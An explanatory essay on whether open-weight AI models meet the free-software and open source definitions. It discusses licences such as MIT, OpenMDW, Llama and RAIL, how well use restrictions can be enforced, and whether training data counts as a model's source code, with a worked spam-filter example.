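# Open-Weight AI Models, the Free-Software Definition and the Meaning of "Open"

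## Free software, open source and the parts of an AI model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to what a user types. Many AI companies now publish the weights of some of their models, often under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows nearly any use, change and redistribution. Is a model whose weights are published under such a licence free software?

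Programmers settled on a fairly precise definition of "free software" long before anyone published a large language model. They had in mind programs that humans write line by line. An AI model is only partly that kind of program, so the definition needs some adapting before it can apply.

### The four freedoms

Richard Stallman began the free software movement in 1983 and founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) two years later. The FSF maintains the movement's definition, which appears on the website of the GNU Project, the free operating system that Stallman launched in 1984. "Free" refers to liberty, so a free program may cost money. Under the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms:

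- Freedom 0: to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose".
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works, and to change it so that it does what the user wants.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies to other people.
- Freedom 3: to pass on copies of one's own modified versions.

The list of freedoms starts at 0 for historical reasons. It had three entries around 1990, and the freedom to run a program was added later, when it became clear that this needed stating too. It was put first, as number 0, because it was more basic than the others.

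A program must grant all four freedoms to be free software. The GNU Project accepts that some nonfree programs come closer to this than others, but it regards them all as equally unethical. It also reads each freedom broadly. Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation run the program on any computer, for any kind of job, without telling the developer. A licence that forbids commercial use therefore fails the definition, as does one that the developer can revoke when the user has done nothing wrong.

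Freedom 0 does not guarantee that a program will work well. Code that arbitrarily rejects some inputs can still be free, because users with freedoms 1 and 3 can remove that behavior and share the modified version. By the same reasoning, a language model would not violate freedom 0 merely by refusing certain requests. The user's remedy would be to change the model, so it matters a good deal whether the user can actually do so.

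### Source code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and for many languages a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Someone who has only the compiled version can run and copy it, but will find it hard to learn how it works or change it. The definition therefore makes access to source code a precondition of freedoms 1 and 3 only.

The GNU Project defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in", and adds that whatever form a developer actually changes to develop the program is the source code of that developer's version. The definition therefore depends on how developers work rather than on file type or programming language, and it excludes deliberately obscured code. People can also apply it to things that nobody wrote in a programming language. One of the main disputes about AI models is whether the "preferred form"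 is the weights, the training data or some combination.

Freedom 1 also requires that users be able to run their changed version in place of the original. Some devices check a digital signature and run only the manufacturer's programs. The GNU Project classes the programs inside such devices as nonfree even when their source code is free.

### Copyleft

A developer can make a program free by giving up its copyright and placing it in the public domain. But according to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, a middleman can then make a few changes to the program and sell the result as a proprietary product. People who get the program from the middleman don't receive the freedoms the author intended them to have.

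Copyleft uses copyright to close this gap. The author keeps the copyright and grants everyone the right to use, change and redistribute the program, provided that anyone who redistributes it, changed or not, passes on the same rights. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License, or GPL. A variant called the Affero GPL also requires anyone who runs a modified version on a server as a public service to release that version's source code.

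Permissive licences, unlike copyleft ones, do not require modified versions to carry the same freedoms. A company may take a program under the MIT licence, improve it and keep the improvements secret. The GNU Project recommends copyleft but does not require it, and considers free software without copyleft ethical too. A typical open-weight licence therefore does not make a model non-free merely by lacking copyleft. However, someone's fine-tuned version of the model may reach users with fewer freedoms than the original.

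### From Debian's guidelines to the Open Source Definition

"Open source" came later, through a different document. Debian, a volunteer project that assembles an operating system from free programs, needed a rule for deciding which programs qualified. Bruce Perens drafted one, other Debian developers refined it by e-mail over a month, and the project ratified it as the Debian Free Software Guidelines on 5 July 1997 (Debian, 1997).

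Early in 1998 the software company Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser, and on 3 February a small group met in Palo Alto, California, to discuss how to build on the attention. The Open Source Initiative (2006) recounts that the group thought Netscape's business reasons would persuade others. They wanted a name that would distinguish their approach from "free software", a label they found too philosophical and political, and Christine Peterson suggested "open source". Later that month Perens and Eric Raymond founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), and Perens turned Debian's guidelines into the Open Source Definition, mainly by deleting the references to Debian.

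The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) has ten criteria, nearly all of them conditions on a program's licence. The licence must allow anyone to redistribute the program and to make and distribute modified versions. It must not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so a developer may not exclude businesses or genetic researchers, for example. Another criterion concerns the source code. Debian's 1997 version required only that a program include it, but the present text adds that it must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". This is nearly the same as the GNU Project's test, so both traditions tie openness to the form in which people make changes.

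The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative approve almost the same licences, including MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL, but they disagree about why such licensing matters. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman argues that free software is an ethical imperative and nonfree software a social problem, whereas open source treats the same programs as a better way to get powerful and reliable software. He gives the example of a proprietary program that works very well. An open source enthusiast would be surprised and ask for a copy, while a free software activist would turn the program down and support a project to replace it.

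Stallman's description of the open source movement is hostile and dated. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James calls the freedoms to use, study, modify and share software the core tenets of the open source movement. The essay still makes practical arguments about innovation and collaboration throughout, but on AI the two organisations now start from much the same list of freedoms.

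A few programs qualify as open source but not as free software. Stallman knows of no released free-software source code that would fail to qualify as open source. The licence of Open Watcom, a set of compilers, does not let users make a modified version and keep it for private use, so the FSF rejects it. Software on signature-checking devices is a larger category. Many Android products contain a copy of the Linux kernel that the owner cannot usefully replace, but people call it open source because its source code is available.

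### The parts of a model

An ordinary program consists of source code and, usually, a compiled version. An AI model has more parts:

- The architecture is the plan of the calculation: how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect.
- The inference code is the program that loads the weights, applies them to a user's input and produces a response.
- The weights are the learned numbers, billions or trillions of them in a large model.
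- The training data are the text, images or other examples from which the model learned those numbers.
- The data-preparation code collects this material, filters it and puts it into a usable format.
- The training code carries out the learning.
- The settings, which engineers call hyperparameters, are choices that the developer makes before or during training, such as how much text to process at a time.

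People have worried about how these parts fit free-software licensing for at least a decade. In *Machine learning and copyleft*, a December 2016 post to a free-software mailing list, Hartley (2016) described a training program that turns a dataset into a trained model and an inference program that uses the model to produce output. Hartley supposed that both programs carried the GPL. The trained model, which Hartley described as a few arrays of numbers, is harder to fit into free-software licensing because nobody wrote those numbers and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Slides from an FSF talk at FOSDEM, a conference for free-software developers, similarly separate the software elements of machine learning from the non-software elements. The slides list training data and settings as non-software elements and state that these have no equivalent of source code.

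### Training, fine-tuning and retraining

Training a language model begins with weights that are more or less random. The training code feeds in a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The code then measures how unlikely the model rated the token that really came next. This measure is the loss. For every weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the code moves the weight a little that way. In the simplest version of the rule,

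new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

where the slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a setting that controls the size of the step. The code repeats this over the whole body of text.

DeepSeek-V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, illustrates the scale. The larger of its two versions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained this version on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which means at least about 350,000 rounds of adjustment. The company held the learning rate at 0.0002 for most of the run and cut it to a tenth by the end. For most of the weights, it used a more elaborate rule than the one above, based on the same principle.

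This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. DeepSeek then made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. It trained each on examples from its area and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training code adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

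Fine-tuning takes a model's finished weights and trains them further on new data. The new dataset can be tiny compared with the original. For instance, a law firm could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own contracts. It would need the weights, the contracts, suitable computers and any training program that supports the architecture, but not the text on which the developer first trained the model. Developers also fine-tune their own models this way, as DeepSeek did with its specialists.

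Retraining from scratch starts from random numbers instead of the published weights and repeats the whole training process. It requires the training data, the training code, the settings and roughly as much computing power as the developer used, but it permits changes that fine-tuning cannot make. Someone who suspects that certain documents distort a model's answers can remove them and train a new model without them. Fine-tuning can alter the answers, but it starts from weights that those documents helped shape.

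### What a typical release contains

DeepSeek distributes the weights of DeepSeek-V4 for anyone to download. In the model card, a short document that describes a model, DeepSeek (2026) places the weights and the accompanying code under the MIT licence, "a free and open-source license". That is a correct description of the licence. The release it covers looks like this:

| Part | What DeepSeek supplies for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
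|---|---|
| Architecture | A detailed description in the technical report |
| Inference code | Included in the download |
| Weights | Included in the download |
| Settings | Many of them, in the technical report |
| Training data | A general description only |
| Data-preparation code | Not in the download; the report outlines some methods |
| Training code | Not in the download; the report describes the methods |

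DeepSeek's download page has dozens of weight files of 13.9 gigabytes each, a handful of small files, and folders named "inference", "encoding" and "assets", but no folder for training data or training code. The technical report describes the settings in detail, including the number of layers (61) and the schedule for lengthening the training texts, but is much vaguer about the data. The corpus includes web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers, and DeepSeek filtered out machine-generated web content, but a reader could not assemble the same collection from this account. The model card adds that some of the data came from third parties under contract. DeepSeek may have no right to pass that data on. The April version was a preview. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, dates its successor to 13 August and lists it under the MIT licence too.

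Most well-known open-weight releases leave out much the same things as this one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of the training data that the OSI asks for. The European Open Source AI Index had already rated earlier DeepSeek models as open weights at best, for much the same reasons. The exceptions come mostly from research groups. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as models that come with their training data and code. It places NVIDIA's Nemotron models in between, since NVIDIA publishes much but not all of their data.

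Whether a release such as DeepSeek-V4 is free software depends on both what the licence permits and what materials the developer has supplied, two questions that people often confuse. A permissive licence is not enough. A developer could put a compiled program under the MIT licence and keep the source code private. Everyone would be allowed to run, copy and alter the program and share the altered version, but it would not meet the FSF's definition, because users would lack the form in which programmers make changes. A developer could also publish weights, code and every document in the training data but forbid commercial use, and that release would not meet the definition either.

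## The freedoms to run and share: licences and restrictions on use

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run and copy them without the training data. Freedoms 0 and 2 therefore depend on what the licence lets people do with the weights, whom it covers, and what they must do when they pass on a copy.

Many developers use licences that programmers already know. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) names Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi as prominent model families under open source licences with no restrictions on use. DeepSeek released its V3 model with a list of forbidden uses, but put R1 and later V4 under the MIT licence. Others have adopted OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the foundation's request for the OSI's approval, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron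 3 Ultra, Arcee AI's Trinity models, Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 and ByteDance's Seed-X among the releases that use it.

Elsewhere the terms are tighter. BLOOM, a multilingual language model from 2022, has a licence that forbids spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether someone will commit a crime, among other things, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) note in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*. Google's terms for its Gemma models, which *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) quotes, rule out pornography. Meta's Llama licences also shut out some users altogether. The main terms compare as follows:

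| Release | Licence | Forbidden uses | Excluded users | Conditions on sharing | Freedom 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | MIT | None | None | Keep the licence text and copyright notice | Granted |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Trinity, Laguna S 2.1 | OpenMDW-1.1 | None | People who sue, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright | Keep the licence text and notices | Granted, though the lawsuit clause is in dispute |
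| Seed-X | OpenMDW-1.0 | None | People who bring such a suit over a patent | Keep the licence text and notices | Granted |
| Llama 4 | Meta's community licence | A long list, including malware and unlicensed professional practice | The largest technology companies; for multimodal models, people and companies based in the EU | Names of derived models must begin with "Llama" | Denied |
| Gemma (terms as of 2025) | Google's own terms | A list, including pornography | None as a group | Give every recipient a copy of the terms | Denied |
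| BLOOM | BigScience OpenRAIL | A list, including crime prediction | None as a group | Pass on the use restrictions | Denied |

The FSF has published verdicts on the Llama 3.1 licence and on the type of licence BLOOM uses. The other entries in the last column come from applying the FSF's definition to the licence terms.

Even permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require people who pass on a copy to include the text of the licence, and few model developers do. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 4,077 models that carried a permissive label on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found the complete text with only 4.2% of them. Of the 16,408 applications in the same audit, 91.9% included it. Developers who left out the text are unlikely to sue others for doing the same, but for most of these models the only evidence that users have freedoms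 0 and 2, to run and share the model, is a tag on a web page.

### The Llama licences

Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source since Llama 2 in July 2023. It releases them under its own licences, and four of the terms are relevant to the freedoms to run and share.

Under the Llama 3.1 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release must ask Meta for permission to use it, which Meta may refuse. A company that passes the threshold later keeps its rights. Very few companies are that large, but the restriction still fails both the free-software and open source definitions, because neither lets a developer exclude particular users. The OSI made this point about Llama 2 in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which objected only to Meta's use of the term "open source" and did not question its wish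 to hold back competitors.

A second term is the acceptable-use policy, a list of things that users agree not to do. The Llama 4 version, which AboutCode reproduces in its database of licences, forbids practising a profession without a licence, collecting private information without a legal right to it, infringing other people's rights and creating malware. Much of this is already illegal in many countries, but the policy's wording also covers lawful uses, such as a security researcher generating malware to test a program that detects it. The OSI raised a similar objection to the Llama 2 policy, which ruled out uses involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a language model could do a lot of good. The OSI also objected to the duty to obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

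Meta has softened a third term, which forbade people to use Llama 2, Llama 3 or their output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped this ban in July 2024, as the lawyer Mitchell (2024) shows in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. Meta instead required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". The GNU Project accepts rules about how people package a modified version if those rules do not substantively limit the freedom to release it, so the naming rule alone might not make the licence nonfree.

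Finally, Llama 4's licence withholds the right to use and distribute its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. A contributor to the OSI's forum quoted the clause in a discussion of *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. All the Llama 4 models accept images, so the clause covers the whole family and denies these individuals and companies freedoms 0 and 2 entirely.

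In January 2025 the FSF said of the Llama 3.1 licence that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it", as quoted by the technology news site Slashdot in *FSF* (2025). The FSF argued that the licence denies users their freedom and claims for Meta the power to decide which activities to forbid, which only elected legislatures should have. It added that the licence ignores the special problems of machine learning, meaning chiefly access to training data. The OSI agreed soon afterwards, writing in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences fail freedom 0 and two criteria of the Open Source Definition, and that nobody needs a special definition of open source AI to see this. The two organisations agree about use restrictions, though they disagree about training data.

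### Responsible AI Licences

Meta wrote its licences to suit one company, but a group of researchers and lawyers has worked since 2018 on a more general version, the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). A RAIL licence lets people use a model except for a list of forbidden uses. The OpenRAIL variant otherwise lets them use, change and share the model much as an open source licence would, while ResearchRAIL limits them to research.

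These licences pass their restrictions on to later users of the model, through the same mechanism that copyleft uses to pass on freedoms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that such licences commonly oblige the maker of an application to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. If a hospital fine-tunes an OpenRAIL model and a start-up builds an app on the hospital's version, the start-up's customers receive the same list of prohibitions that the hospital did.

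A website run by the RAIL group lets developers assemble a licence from 25 clauses, ten of them compulsory. The compulsory clauses include bans on use for weaponry or warfare, on imitating a real person's face or voice without consent, and on giving medical advice with an unaccredited system. By May 2025, 14 months after the site opened, people had used it to make 308 licences.

These custom licences are much less common than standard ones. In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 repositories on Hugging Face under RAIL licences and 3,566 under the Llama 2 licence, together about a quarter of those they analysed. In May 2025 they put the share of licences with use clauses at 12.1% and the share of open source licences at 61.5%. These appear to be shares of the nearly 650,000 models that had any licence, which would mean about 79,000 models had use clauses. In April 2025 Jewitt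 and colleagues put about 115,000 models, or 19.0% of those with licences, in a similar category. The two teams probably classified unusual licences differently. By either count, more models had use restrictions than in early 2024, but they made up a smaller share of the total.

Some large developers have since followed DeepSeek in dropping use restrictions. Tencent attached use clauses to its Hunyuan-Large model, but Open Invention Network's *August 2026 Insider* (2026) reports that Tencent's next-generation model was released under Apache 2.0. But Stable Diffusion, an image generator, moved from a RAIL licence to an open source one and then back again.

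### The argument for restricting use

The argument for these licences has three premises: developers can foresee harmful uses of their models, a licence can forbid those uses, and forbidding them makes them rarer.

McDuff and colleagues defend foresight by pointing out that developers know the weaknesses of their own models. A translation model that makes many mistakes is harmless for reading a menu but dangerous for reading a prescription. A legislature can hardly write a rule for each model, and any rule may take years, whereas a licence can restrict dangerous uses from the day of release.

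The OSI answers that nobody knows in advance what a general tool will be good for. The Linux kernel's developers did not have to decide whether medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets were acceptable uses, and the kernel now runs in all three. Stallman adds in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that people disagree about what counts as harm. A licence that restricts use settles such disagreements in favour of whoever wrote the program. Stallman himself, for example, supports medical experiments on animals and has encouraged armies to adopt free software so that they can check it for back doors.

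The licences developers have made show little sign of special foresight. All 308 contain the same ten compulsory clauses, whatever the model. Developers rarely chose the optional clauses about death or bodily harm, and McDuff and colleagues suggest that they found it hard to imagine a text model leading to either. If that is right, developers forbid the harms they can already picture. The compulsory clauses also prohibit some uses that few people would call harmful. One covers "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration, or asylum processes", with crime prediction as its example. Read literally, it would stop a charity from using a model to help refugees with their asylum applications.

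The FSF made its own case against RAIL in April 2026. In extracts that Slashdot published that month, it argues that the licences prevent people from using a program for the common good as well as for harm. It also objects that they let a developer look ethical while withholding the training data and code that users need to control their computing. It recommends strong copyleft licences instead, along with government and community support for tools that respect freedom. The objection about looking ethical has some merit, but an MIT licence does not require developers to release training data either, and the FSF does not call MIT unethical for that reason.

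The RAIL group also has an argument that does not depend on foresight. The group says that without use clauses, a worried developer must choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and keeping it private. Some models may have become available only because their developers could attach conditions. This would not persuade the FSF, but it might persuade people who care more about having access to good models.

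### What a licence can forbid

Even if a developer correctly foresees a harm, the licence must describe it clearly enough for a court to enforce the restriction. The Stable Diffusion licence forbids people to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which arguably covers an unfavourable restaurant review because it disparages the chef. In 2023, Kate Downing, an open-source lawyer, criticised the use rules of the RAIL licences and questioned whether they were enforceable. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, agreed that the licences had gaps in their enforcement mechanisms but disputed that a vague rule has no legal effect.

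Mitchell seems right that vagueness alone does not make a term void, since courts often interpret unclear contracts. But even when a vague term is valid, a careful company will avoid lawful uses that it might prohibit, and the term will not deter someone who wants to harass a former partner, because that person will not read the licence.

A bigger problem is that copyright may not protect weights. A software licence is mainly a permission under copyright law. Copying a program without permission infringes copyright, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission and sue people who break them. Without that protection, people need no permission to copy weights, and the conditions become much harder to enforce.

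*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that American copyright law probably does not protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process produces the weights. Developers make many choices before and during training, but they do not choose the individual numbers. Even if those choices amounted to authorship, copyright would not cover the weights, because they serve as instructions for a calculation and copyright excludes purely functional things. A developer could instead claim copyright in the weights as a database of its training material, but that would be awkward for companies that have told courts their models rarely or never store copies of the works they were trained on.

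No court has settled whether model weights are protected, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which also considers protection unlikely. The result might differ in the EU, which has a separate right that protects investment in databases. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover weights, including those of fine-tuned models. However, the EU's Court of Justice has limited the right to investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, and training looks more like creation.

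If copyright does not protect a model's weights, the developer could still rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the contract. Suppose Alice accepts the terms on a developer's page, downloads the weights and posts them on a file-sharing site, where Bob finds them. If copyright protects the weights, Bob is infringing unless he has a licence. If it does not, the developer has no claim against Bob under copyright or contract law and can at most sue Alice. Even that claim might fail, because courts in parts of the United States refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are even weaker, because they may also conflict with competition law.

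When the weights of Meta's first Llama model spread without its permission in 2023, the company sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted them. It gave up after the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices.

The weakness affects copyleft as much as use restrictions. A rule that people must share their fine-tuned weights also depends on a right to stop them from copying the original. The strong copyleft that the FSF recommends therefore works well for training and inference code, which human programmers wrote, but may not work for weights. Permissive licences are affected least because they impose so few conditions. If nobody owns the weights of DeepSeek-V4, the MIT licence gives users a permission they did not need. By the same reasoning, Llama's users may legally have freedoms 0 and 2 despite the licence's restrictions, but this theory is untested and few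 companies would build a product on it.

### Whether people comply

McDuff and colleagues argue that the mere existence of use restrictions deters misuse, because companies employ lawyers to check that they comply with the licences they accept. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but less plausible for an anonymous person without lawyers who makes fake nude images, or for a government. Stallman observes that a state which practises torture will ignore a licence that forbids it, and that its courts will dismiss any suit.

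Restrictions can also deter only people who know about them, and many never hear of them. Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the links from a model to a project, the model had restrictive terms and the project had permissive ones. Among projects built on models with AI-specific licences, such as RAIL and the Llama licences, only 0.4% kept a licence of that kind.

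A second study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat higher figure in a different sample. It followed 232,270 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application, and found that AI-specific licence terms carried over from model to application 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a licence that restricts its use, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a known licence had dropped the restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers some two million models, found that licences also tend to loosen as people fine-tune models, with Gemma's terms and noncommercial licences giving way to permissive ones from one generation of a model family to the next.

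These studies measure labels rather than behaviour. A project with an MIT label may include the model's terms in a file that the researchers did not count, and a project that omits the terms may never do anything they forbid. The 2026 sample also covers only models whose developers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. The figures still show that the obligation to pass on the restrictions, on which RAIL's design depends, is usually not met by the time a model reaches ordinary users.

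Supporters of the licences acknowledge much of this. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a program contains a certain model, but not whether someone is using that model to spread false news. A company that offers a model through its own website can watch for misuse and close accounts, but a developer that has published the weights usually learns of misuse only if somebody reports it.

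According to Henderson and Lemley, no developer had gone to court over licence terms restricting use by late 2024, although they saw ideal test cases in open image generators. Almost all of these models' licences forbid sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people used the models to make such images. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites offering them, but under California's business law. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should ban harmful uses of AI directly, which is close to what the FSF says about Llama. None of these studies measured misuse, so they do not show whether models with use restrictions are misused less than similar models without them.

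### OpenMDW

The OpenMDW licence addresses uncertainty about who owns what in a model. A release may contain documents, data and weights as well as code, which copyright protects, and different laws may apply to each. Apache 2.0 and MIT date from when a release was mostly source code. The Linux Foundation published the first version of OpenMDW in 2025 and version 1.1 in May 2026. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a survey on the licence's own website, counted 48 groups of models using it, from 12 groups of publishers, by the end of August.

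The licence is less than a page long. It lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", under whatever copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights those materials contain. Users therefore do not need to know which of these rights exist. If a European court decides that the database right protects weights, the licence already covers it. Anyone who shares the materials must include the licence and any notices of origin. The licence explicitly places no conditions on a model's output, whereas MIT and Apache 2.0 do not mention output and some companies' terms restrict it.

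A developer can only grant rights that it has. Under OpenMDW, users are responsible for clearing other people's rights, which can be a burden. Jewitt and colleagues describe all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model under Apache 2.0 that 1,656 applications use. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence, which by default leaves all rights with their creators, and three require derived works to keep the same terms. Whether those rights and terms extend to the weights depends on whether weights count as a copy or adaptation of the training data, which no licence on the model can decide.

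OpenMDW also does not require developers to release any particular materials. As TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains, it only defines the rights to the materials they choose to share. A developer can therefore release weights alone under the licence.

Version 1.1 has met opposition at the OSI over its rule on lawsuits. Anyone who sues, claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Apache 2.0 has a similar rule for patents alone. The addition of copyright matters because authors are suing AI companies over training. A novelist who sued, claiming that Nemotron infringed the copyright in her books, would lose permission to use it. She doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, so this looks like the kind of revocation that the free-software definition rules out.

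Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, raised a different objection, that the rule applies to everything in a release at once, so a claim about one dataset could end someone's right to use an unrelated program that came with it. This may breach the Open Source Definition's ban on restricting other software. Another reply in *For Approval* defended the rule as milder than the alternatives, because NVIDIA's older licence also ends if a user sues over copyright or patents, and the Llama licence ends over any intellectual-property claim, even one about a model's output. On 29 August 2026 Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, suggested that the OSI instead consider version 1.0, which has only the patent rule, and return to the copyright question once the law on training is clearer. The review was still open then.

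## The freedoms to study and change: what counts as a model's source code

Most people who deny that permissively licensed open-weight models are free software rely on the requirement for source code. Their argument has five steps:

1. The freedoms to study a program, change it and share changed versions require its source code.
2. Source code is the preferred form of the program for making changes.
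3. For an AI model, that form includes the training data.
4. Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data.
5. Such releases are therefore not free software, whatever their licence.

Steps 1 and 2 restate the free-software definition, and DeepSeek-V4 is a typical example of step 4. Most of the dispute is about step 3. Bruce Perens, who drafted the guidelines that became the Open Source Definition, accepts step 3 without qualification. His two rules for open source AI, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, are that the software that runs the system must meet the original definition and that the training data must meet it too, because "the training data is the source code for the AI model". FOSS Force considers these rules too general to be much use, since they do not deal with the practical problems of training data.

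It seems reasonable to treat a model as part of the program that uses it, although one could also avoid the conclusion by denying that weights are a program at all. When contributors to Fedora, another free operating system, asked in *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch* whether they could distribute weights, one person replied that weights were content rather than code, and that there was no obstacle if the licence complied with Fedora's policy and the weights worked with its software. But weights control what a program does in a way that a picture or a font does not. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on Debian's code-hosting site, gives the example of software that helps to moderate comments on a website. The model drives the decision about each comment, and a forum for frank discussion of sex would need different decisions from a site for children. Freedom 1 exists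 to let users make that sort of change.

### A spam filter with two wrong labels

A very small model shows what users gain from having the training data. Suppose someone labels six e-mails as spam and four as good, then trains a spam filter on them. For each word, the training code counts how many messages of each kind contain it. "Refund" appears in three of the spam messages and none of the good ones.

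The code then turns these counts into probabilities. It adds one to the number of messages that contain the word and one to the number that do not, so the total rises by two. This add-one smoothing prevents a word that has not yet appeared in good mail from getting a probability of zero there. With this method, "refund" is three times as likely to appear in spam as in good mail.

Now suppose that two of the three "refund" messages were genuine letters from a shop, which the person labelling them marked as spam by mistake. Correcting the labels leaves four spam messages and six good ones, with "refund" in one of the spam messages and two of the good ones. Retraining makes the word slight evidence that a message is good:

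| | Probability of "refund" in spam | Probability of "refund" in good mail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | (3 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.5 | (0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.167 | 3 |
| Corrected labels | (1 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.333 | (2 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.375 | 0.89 |

The filter's weights are these two probabilities, a similar pair for every other word, and the overall share of spam. Someone who has only the weights can read the numbers for "refund" and overwrite them. If the filter also stores its counts, they can fine-tune it, and four new good messages containing the word would bring the ratio down to 1. A shop that kept losing customers' refund requests would notice the fault and could repair it this way without seeing the ten original messages.

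However, the shop could not find out why the ratio was 3. The code produces a probability of 0.5 from three messages in six, from 49 in 98, or from no messages at all. The weights don't show whether a number reflects a labelling mistake or a fact about spam. The two mislabelled letters also contained other words, perhaps "order" and "delivery", whose numbers are wrong for the same reason, and the shop would have to find each of them by noticing the mistakes it causes.

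Even words that appear in neither letter have the wrong numbers, because the totals are wrong. A word that occurs in two genuine spam messages and no good ones has a ratio of 2.25 instead of 4. A user with the data can fix all of this by changing two labels and retraining.

Both tasks are harder with a language model. It has no single number for "refund" that someone could look up, because what it has learned about the word is spread over a huge number of weights. Its training text runs to trillions of words, too many for anyone to read through looking for mistakes.

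### The case for weights as source

The free-software definition treats source code as the form of a program that developers actually change, so people who regard weights as source base their argument on what developers do. *A Different Take on AI* (2025), by the Debian developer Sam Hartman, makes this case. Someone who builds a program around a language model often fine-tunes several base models on the same small dataset, keeps the one that performs best, and switches when a better one appears. They never edit the base model's training text. Hartman concludes that, for almost everyone outside the largest companies, the preferred form for modifying a base model is the model itself. Hartman would still require the program's author to publish the fine-tuning data and scripts, because users could realistically repeat that step.

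Hartman also doubts that volunteers could use the full training data if they had it. DeepSeek built one of its mathematics models by further training an earlier coding model on text about mathematics selected from Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages. To treat that data as source, a volunteer would need Common Crawl, the filtering scripts, their random settings, and the training data of any model that helped with the filtering. They would also need the same kinds of material for the coding model. The filtered text is small enough to search, but Hartman does not expect to find the passages that cause a particular bias, and thinks further training is a better way to change that bias. A rule requiring the data might therefore help only the companies rich enough to use it and leave ordinary users with fewer models to choose from.

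A contributor to *Training data access*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues against comparing a model to a compiled program. Source code describes a program completely, in a language people can read, and is itself a form of the program, whereas training data is separate from the model. The weights define the same calculation whether or not anyone knows the data, and a person who had read every training document would usually still not know why the model gave a certain answer. Nor can a developer change the model just by editing the data, as they would with code. On this view, the data is useful for understanding and changing a model, but neither necessary nor sufficient.

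This is a good objection to Perens's rule, which equates the data with source code. It is weaker against step 3, which requires only that the data be part of what people would want to have to make changes. The spam filter's data is not a readable version of the filter either, but it was by far the best place to correct the filter.

The argument from what developers do is also weaker than it appears, because the developer of a base model works on more than the weights. DeepSeek fine-tunes its models, but it also chose which web pages to filter out before training V4, and changing that choice later would have required a new training run. If source is whatever the developer changes, DeepSeek's source includes the data and the code that prepares it. Hartman describes what people do with the models they receive, which depends partly on what they were given. People outside DeepSeek don't edit V4's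 training data because they don't have it.

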